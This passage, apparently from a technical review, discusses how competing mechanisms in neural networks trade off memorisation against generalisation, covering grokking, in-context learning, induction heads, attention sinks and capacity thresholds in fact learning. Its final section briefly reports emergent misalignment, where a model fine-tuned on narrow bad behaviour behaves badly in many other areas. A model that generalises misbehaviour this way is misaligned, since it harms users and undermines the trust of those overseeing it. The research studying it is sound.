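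The loss term grows in proportion to $n$, but the complexity term grows only in proportion to $\log n$. A simple solution might have a loss of 0.10 and a complexity of 10, while a complex one might have a loss of 0.09 and a complexity of 40.

| Samples | Simple solution | Complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 1,268 |
| 31,000 | 3,203 | 3,204 |
| 100,000 | 10,115 | 9,461 |

The posterior favours the simple solution up to about 31,000 samples and the complex one after that. In the regression problem, ridge regression is the simple solution and the memorising predictor is the complex one. As the number of tasks grows, the memorising predictor becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks, and both changes delay the switch. If the difference in loss were 0.005 instead of 0.01, the switch would happen at about 67,000 samples.

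To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for fully trained networks. In networks that memorised, $\lambda$ rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where transience began, as the explanation requires. Above 32 tasks, however, the estimate stopped rising, which they had not expected. They suggest that these networks may have implemented the memorising predictor incompletely.

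A more basic problem is that the formula always favours the solution with the lower loss eventually. For any finite number of tasks, the networks should at some point stop using ridge regression, yet those trained on 362 or more tasks showed no sign of doing so. Carroll and colleagues mention limited capacity, too little training and networks losing their ability to change as possible reasons, but leave the question open.

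The formula also does not apply directly to grokking. There, the memorising and generalising circuits both fit the training set, so their losses are about equal and the simpler circuit should be favoured from the start. The formula's terms do not explain a long delay. Carroll and colleagues point out that smaller terms omitted from the formula could allow a change towards lower complexity.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the trade-off into a model that predicts actual outputs. They treat a network's prediction as a blend of the ideal memorising predictor and the ideal generalising predictor. The weights come from the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising,

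$$\gamma\,T^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \bigl(C_M^{\,\beta} - C_G^{\,\beta}\bigr)\ln 2$$

where $T$ is the amount of training and $\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss. $C_M$ and $C_G$ measure the complexity of the memorising and generalising predictors. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data and taking the size of the smallest file. A longer list of tasks makes a larger file for the memorising predictor.

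For each setting, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the model's only free parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to checkpoints from 11 training runs. They tested the model on regression, on labelling items, and on a task in which the network sees balls drawn from one of $K$ urns and predicts the next colour. The blend closely matched the networks' outputs, explaining on average 97% of the variation in regression. The predicted weights correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with a measure of how close each network was to the memorising predictor.

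The model also says when a network should switch from generalising to memorising:

$$T^* = \left[\frac{\bigl(C_M^{\,\beta} - C_G^{\,\beta}\bigr)\ln 2}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term and halving the advantage in loss would multiply the delay before the switch by 16. So the delay should grow faster than the number of tasks. It did in the urn task, although the two longest delays departed from the predicted curve.

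Wider MLP layers made networks memorise more, as in Park and colleagues' experiments. The fitted model has a smaller $\beta$ for wider networks, which means that complexity counts for less. But $\beta$ was fitted separately at each width, so the fit describes the effect of width without explaining it. The fit could look the same if wider networks memorised faster.

### Why a posterior need not describe gradient descent

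A posterior compares all regions of weight space at once, but gradient descent follows a single path from its starting weights and can miss a good solution that is hard to reach from there. The posterior also does not depend on the random seed, the learning rate or the order in which circuits form, all of which can affect a trained network. The posterior's $n$ has no exact counterpart in training because it counts samples, not steps. Carroll and colleagues accept these differences. They expect some similar principle to govern gradient descent, but they do not claim to know its form.

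The two also differ in how quickly the change happens. In the example with losses of 0.10 and 0.09, the posterior goes from ten to one in favour of the simple solution to ten to one against it between about 30,800 and 31,300 samples, an increase in data of under 2%. In Park and colleagues' networks, pair retrieval took over from pair inference much more gradually. Wurgaft and colleagues' model can reproduce a gradual change, but only because $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, which set how fast the evidence builds up, are fitted to real networks. The model therefore already includes some information about learning speed and is less purely Bayesian than it looks. It also leaves out the first part of training, before the two predictors describe the network well, which is when an early race would take place.

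Most of the observations so far fit both explanations. More tasks make memorisation slower and also more complex. Greater width may speed it up, make complexity matter less, or simply provide more room. Three kinds of experiment are more informative:

1. Changing the speed of one circuit while leaving both solutions as they are. Slowing the induction head doubled the threshold, and the posterior should have stayed the same. At the threshold near 94 chains, speed clearly matters.
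2. Repeating a run with many seeds at the threshold. The posterior is identical for all of them, and Wurgaft and colleagues' formula gives an even blend when the odds are equal. Individual networks in *Distinct mechanisms* mostly went one way or the other.
3. Continuing to train after the race is over. Networks with somewhat more than 94 chains later gave up the faster circuit for one with a lower loss. Speed of formation alone does not explain that.

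So relative speed probably decides which strategy a network adopts early on, while the difference in loss decides what replaces it later, provided the network has enough capacity and time. Whether complexity plays a separate role is less clear, since the memorising strategy could appear late just because it takes long to learn. The research groups overlap, as Reddy co-wrote both papers on learning speed and the one by Wurgaft and colleagues.

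The reported thresholds are hard to compare, because they mark different events.

| Work | What the network can store | Threshold | What changes there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, eight layers | regression tasks | 16,384–32,768 | more training begins to favour ridge regression |
| Raventós and colleagues, four layers | regression tasks | 2,048–4,096 | the same |
| Carroll and colleagues | regression tasks | between 128 and 362 | finished networks behave like ridge regression |
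| Park and colleagues | Markov chains | about 64 | predictions on new chains improve abruptly |
| *Distinct mechanisms* | Markov chains | about 94 | an induction head forms |
| *Distinct mechanisms* | Markov chains | about 7,000 | memorisation never takes over |
| Nguyen and Reddy | labelled items | about 10,000 | the network learns to copy |

Researchers still disagree about what happens when the number of tasks is large. Raventós and colleagues found that their networks only ever moved closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising in the urn task even with many urns, which they take as evidence against a permanent change. The tasks differ, so both may be right. The drift could also be too slow to notice in a run of ordinary length when the memorising predictor is only slightly better.

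Starting with a network that has already memorised its tasks could help to settle this. Carroll and colleagues' task sets are nested, so each larger set contains all the tasks in the smaller ones. One could train a network on 128 tasks until it has memorised them, then add tasks a few at a time until there are more than 362. If it keeps memorising, networks that start from random weights probably stay with ridge regression because the memorising solution is hard to reach. If it switches to ridge regression, the more likely reasons are limited capacity or a bias towards the simpler solution, and repeating the test with a wider network would help to tell those apart.

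## What has been seen in language models

In the experiments on training tasks, researchers knew what a network could memorise and could train it until it had done so. They can do neither in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. Nobody can divide that text into a list of tasks, and the model sees most of it only once, so it never fits its whole training set, the point at which grokking starts.

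To show directly that mechanisms compete in a language model, researchers would have to find two of them and show that hindering one helps the other. A curve that resembles a result from a toy model is weaker evidence, because the resemblance may have another cause. Some comparisons are looser still and are only analogies.

### Capacity and generalisation

Huang and colleagues found that a network too small to memorise its addition pairs could still learn the rule. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with text.

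The researchers first measured memorisation capacity. They trained models with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. The training data were sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which contain no general pattern to learn. Each token holds 11 bits, so a sequence holds 704. As the researchers added sequences, the amount of stored information rose and then levelled off at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for the weights raised the average only to 3.83 bits per parameter.

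These figures vary with the experimental setup. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares them with an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which Allen-Zhu and Li obtained with invented facts. Song and Ye found only 0.785 bits per parameter in their small transformers, where each example had one random label instead of 64 random tokens. The amount stored also depends on training time. One of Morris and colleagues' models, trained on 8 million sequences, had filled only a little over half its capacity when training ended, even after about 250 passes through the data.

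Morris and colleagues then replaced the random tokens with deduplicated 64-token passages of web text. With small training sets, the models memorised the passages and predicted new text badly. The test loss began to improve only when the training set held more information than the model could store, at roughly 100,000 passages, depending on the model's size. The test loss got worse just before that point, so the curve shows double descent as the dataset grows. They suggest that a model that has run out of capacity must share information between passages, which leads to generalisation.

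Their measure of memorisation also fell on large datasets, as if general knowledge had displaced stored passages. But part of this fall follows from the definition. They compare the probability $\hat p(x)$ that the model gives a passage with the probability $p(x)$ from a reference model that has seen far more text. Their estimate of the memorised bits comes to

$$\max\left(0,\ \log_2\frac{\hat p(x)}{p(x)}\right)$$

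If the reference gives a passage a probability of $2^{-200}$ and the model gives it $2^{-150}$, the model has memorised 50 bits. If the model gives it $2^{-220}$, the measure is zero, even if the model has stored something about the passage. When the measure falls, the model has lost advantage over the reference on its own training text, but it has not necessarily erased anything.

The text results are consistent with the idea that limited capacity pushes a model towards general solutions, but nobody looked for the circuits. Morris and colleagues call the improvement "grokking", although it appears between models with different training sets. It does not show that any single model generalised late.

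The capacity figure of 3.6 bits per parameter helps estimate what larger models can memorise. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a language model from 2024, could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Its training text takes up about 7 terabytes, almost 2,000 times as much, and would still be about 200 times too large if compressed tenfold. Such a model cannot memorise its whole training set before it generalises, but it could still memorise a small part that it sees often and generalise from that part afterwards.

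### Critical data size and delayed generalisation

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find a critical dataset size for language. Its main models were language models only in a loose sense, since they were one-layer transformers trained from scratch to classify reviews as positive or negative. The researchers produced grokking on 21,072 film reviews by multiplying the starting weights by ten and using a weak weight decay of 0.01. Test accuracy stayed near 50% until about step 350,000, then rose to about 87%.

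Lyu and colleagues' theory predicts a delay under these conditions, and Zhu and colleagues give nearly the same formula. Their result therefore shows that grokking can be produced on real text, but not that it happens in ordinary training.

The effect of dataset size was also more gradual than in modular addition. On Yelp reviews, cutting the training set to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about 5%. The researchers defined the critical size as the smallest dataset that gives a chosen test accuracy, which may differ from the size at which two circuits are equally efficient.

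On the film reviews, this critical data size rose with model size, whereas Huang and colleagues' threshold for addition fell. The results may not conflict, since the definitions and tasks differ. Multiplying the starting weights by ten may also have harmed the larger models more. Zhu and colleagues warn that normal language models, with better regularisation and more varied data, usually improve with size.

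Later work looked for delayed generalisation in checkpoints from real pretraining runs. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) uses ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. The study counts a training sample as memorised once its loss is low and stays low. It then measures when the model starts to answer test questions correctly in mathematics, code, common sense and specialist subjects. Each area has 10,000 training samples and 10,000 test samples.

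This design can show that good answers come after low training loss, but the delay is hard to interpret. A mathematics question may be harder than predicting the next word of a document about mathematics. The study also concentrates on questions that the model answers consistently by the end of training, so the model must have started answering each one correctly at some point. OLMoE trained on about 5 trillion tokens, so evenly spaced checkpoints would be about 500 billion tokens apart, and a sudden change could look the same as a slow one.

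*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracks how a model's internal representations change as it learns to generalise about grammar. It uses BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. Grammar that improves late in training resembles grokking, but calling it circuit competition would require finding an earlier mechanism that the later one displaced.

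### Induction heads in models with about a billion parameters

Induction heads are a better place to look for such a mechanism, because researchers can recognise them in large models. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked them across up to ten checkpoints of three models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

The test sequences were random tokens, with a pair AB somewhere in the middle and a second A at the end. Xu counted a head as an induction head if, at the second A, it gave B at least 50 times the average attention it gave other positions.

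Xu also tracked attention sinks, heads that give most of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is. A head counts as a sink in the table if its preference for the first token is at least thirtyfold.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the whole training run | 300 billion | 3,048 billion | 5,117 billion |
| First checkpoint with three induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
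| Checkpoint examined before that | 1.1 billion | 10 billion | none |
| Share of sinks at around 100 billion tokens | 46% | 7% | 42% |
| First checkpoint at which half the heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
| Share of sinks at the end | 58% | 81% | 76% |

Pythia was trained on the Pile text collection, and Xu gives the other two models' data as DCLM, a newer web collection. The difference between 6 and about 20 billion tokens suggests that the data affect when induction heads form, but the evidence is weak. There is only one run of each model, and the models' designs also differ. For OLMoE, 20 billion tokens is the first published checkpoint, so its induction heads may have formed much earlier. OLMo had two of its three final induction heads by 10 billion tokens.

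Pythia's figure is also an upper limit. In a separate check of the method, Xu found a head with a preference of 125 to 1 at step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. This is close to the range of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads appear.

Sinks mostly came after the induction heads. In OLMo, their share jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, at 117 and 264 billion tokens. In Pythia and OLMoE, it rose gradually. Attention heads therefore did not all take on their final roles at a single moment, and the induction transition is only one of the changes. In Pythia, the first sinks were already present at the 6-billion-token checkpoint, so finer checkpoints would be needed to tell whether they came after the induction heads.

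### What happens to induction heads later

The induction heads at the end of training were often not the ones that formed first. In each model, only about a third of the heads in either the early or the final group were in both. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads initially favored the token to copy by 165 to 1 and 156 to 1, but these ratios fell to about 3 to 1 and 1 to 1.

Xu then removed groups of heads to see whether they still mattered. Three early induction heads in Pythia later became attention sinks. Removing them soon after they formed lowered accuracy on the copying test by 10.2 percentage points, while removing them at the end of training made almost no difference. In OLMoE, a former induction head had come to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token. Removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, because copying what followed an earlier occurrence involves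 finding that occurrence.

A head that gives nearly all its attention to the first token has little left for copying. This is literal competition, like that in the first layer of the small transformer in *Strategy Coopetition*. But Xu did not test whether heads would have remained induction heads if they had been prevented from becoming sinks. Other heads may have taken over the copying first, leaving these heads free for a new role. The removal experiments are good evidence of what each head does and when, but their results are only consistent with competition and do not establish it.

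The removal results also weakly suggest that copying got worse. Removing Pythia's early heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, so accuracy must have been at least 10.2% before the removal, yet it was only about 4–5% by the end of training. A model that understands real text better may expect less repetition in random text. But random tokens are a narrow test, and performance on more natural tasks suggests the opposite.

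In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) examined few-shot tasks in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In a typical task, the prompt gives ten examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and then a new word for the model to respond to in the same way. The model cannot do this by copying alone, because the answer does not appear in the prompt.

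The researchers compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples in the prompt demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the examples' answers so that the examples no longer revealed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts. If this made the right answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

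Induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlapped, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. This correlation had misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads without regard to the overlap, accuracy fell noticeably. When they kept the strongest function-vector heads, removing induction heads lowered accuracy only slightly, and in models above a billion parameters it did so no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy a great deal.

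Olsson and colleagues had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more in most of the larger models. Both findings can be right because they concern different abilities with the same name.

In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads only around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction helps the model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism, then fades once that mechanism works. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention is more divided. They think this less likely, since removing function-vector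 heads with low induction scores also harms performance considerably.

If induction is a stepping stone to function-vector heads, the two mechanisms interact more like those in *Strategy Coopetition*, which both help and compete with each other, than like those in grokking. Induction, the simpler mechanism, would help the function-vector mechanism form and then be replaced by it in the same head. Yin and Steinhardt did not remove induction heads during training, but they propose this as the next test. If removing them delayed or prevented the formation of function-vector heads, that would directly support the stepping-stone idea.

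It is unclear how this fits with Xu's finding that Pythia's early induction heads became attention sinks. Xu sorted heads by where they attend, whereas function-vector heads are defined by the effect of their output. Xu's removal test did not include a task with examples, so a head that looked useless on random tokens could still have mattered for such a task.

Neither study shows in-context learning fading in a production-scale model. In the Pythia models, accuracy on tasks with examples began to improve when induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually to the end of training. A better way of learning from context seems to have replaced an earlier one, whereas in the image task learning from context disappeared. The closest case is still the one Anand and colleagues found in the much smaller MultiBERTs, which lost one form of the ability.

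The Pythia result doesn't rule out fading in other models, because the largest Pythia model in the study had 6.9 billion parameters and its training run was short by current standards. One reason to expect ICL to last is that ordinary text, unlike the image task with its fixed labels, constantly introduces new names and facts that a model can't have memorized.

### Thresholds in the data mixture

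The strongest evidence of competition for limited capacity comes from work on how models learn facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed ordinary web text with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They worded every fact in several ways and tested whether the model could complete a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

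With 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens, small models learned almost none of the facts, but above a certain model size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. The share of biographies in the training data had a similar threshold. Accuracy for a model with 70 million parameters stayed near zero when biographies made up 10–25% of its data, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% when the share was 40%.

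Something about the additional web text, rather than too little exposure to the biographies, prevented the models from learning the facts. When the smaller model's training at a 20% share was extended to 16 times the original length, it saw each biography about 3,000 times and still knew almost nothing. At a 40% share, the same model had already begun to learn after seeing each one about 400 times.

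Gu and colleagues explain this with a model that has a fixed capacity $M$ and uses it wherever it lowers the loss most. Suppose that biographies make up a share $r$ of the data and that each fact accounts for a fraction $p$ of the biography data. One more bit spent on facts then lowers the total loss by $rp$. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as $A M^{-\alpha}$, one more bit spent on web text lowers the total loss by

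$$(1-r)\,A\,\alpha\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

This gain is large for a small model, so the model uses all its capacity for web text. As capacity grows, the model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, and the gain shrinks. Although capacity grows smoothly, its best use changes abruptly once the gain falls below $rp$. Every further bit then goes to the facts until the model has stored them all.

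The explanation also predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model of size $M$ learns a fact is proportional to $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The loss on web text gives an estimate of 0.283 for $\alpha$, so doubling a model's size should lower this frequency by a factor of about 2.4. In an experiment with biographies that appeared at different frequencies, the factor was about 2.2.

A model can also learn more facts from fewer biographies. If biographies keep the same share of the training data, discarding some makes each of the others appear more often. One model learned almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million biographies. When trained on only a quarter of them, it could answer 23.5% of the questions about the full set, so it had evidently learned nearly all the facts it still saw. Keeping 56.25% of the biographies raised accuracy to 39.8%, but keeping 62.5% returned it to near zero.

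These controlled interventions show directly that one body of data can keep a model from learning another. They are only analogous to circuit competition in grokking, where both circuits fit the same examples. The web text and the biographies contain different information, so learning one does not make the other unnecessary. The closest toy result is Huang and colleagues' mixed-task experiment, in which random subtraction answers kept small networks from learning addition.

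Capacity may not be the whole explanation either. Between two appearances of a biography, the model trains on a lot of web text, which could overwrite what it has just stored. Raising the share of biographies in the training data, or using fewer distinct ones, shortens this gap. Forgetting would therefore produce some of the same effects as limited capacity, although Gu and colleagues' theory also predicts how the threshold depends on model size.

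The threshold may not be permanent. The training time needed to reach 40% accuracy rose faster than exponentially as the share of biographies fell, much as the time to grok does when the dataset shrinks. A model below the threshold might eventually learn the facts, but the training would cost too much to be practical.

The thresholds matter for the dispute over whether abilities emerge suddenly, because they appeared in the loss as well as in accuracy, so the scoring method did not create them. They also appeared when the researchers replaced the biographies with a mathematics collection that included worked examples of finding the slope between two points. With coordinates from 0 to 99, there are about 99 million possible slope questions, so the model probably had to learn a procedure instead of storing answers.

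For published models, the evidence is only a pattern consistent with the theory. Gu and colleagues tested three families, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, on questions about people and things of varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. Larger models generally knew about less popular subjects, roughly as the theory predicts, but page views are a crude measure of how often a fact occurs in the training data. Gu and colleagues also expect less abrupt changes with real training data, because its contents vary in difficulty and each kind of fact can have its own threshold.

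### Narrow and general solutions in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, might also involve a choice between two solutions. A model fine-tuned on examples of bad behaviour in one narrow area sometimes starts to behave badly in many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The model could in principle have learned a narrow rule that fits the same examples instead.

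Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find such alternatives by changing the learning schedule in one fine-tuning task. They found no strong run that fitted the training data as well and behaved better elsewhere, though a narrow solution may still exist that these schedules did not reach. They could also predict the model's later behaviour on individual questions from its activations before fine-tuning. What a model has already learned may therefore influence which solution it reaches, much as the starting weights do in the toy tasks. But without two identified circuits, or a measurement of the parameter norm each requires, the comparison with grokking remains an analogy.
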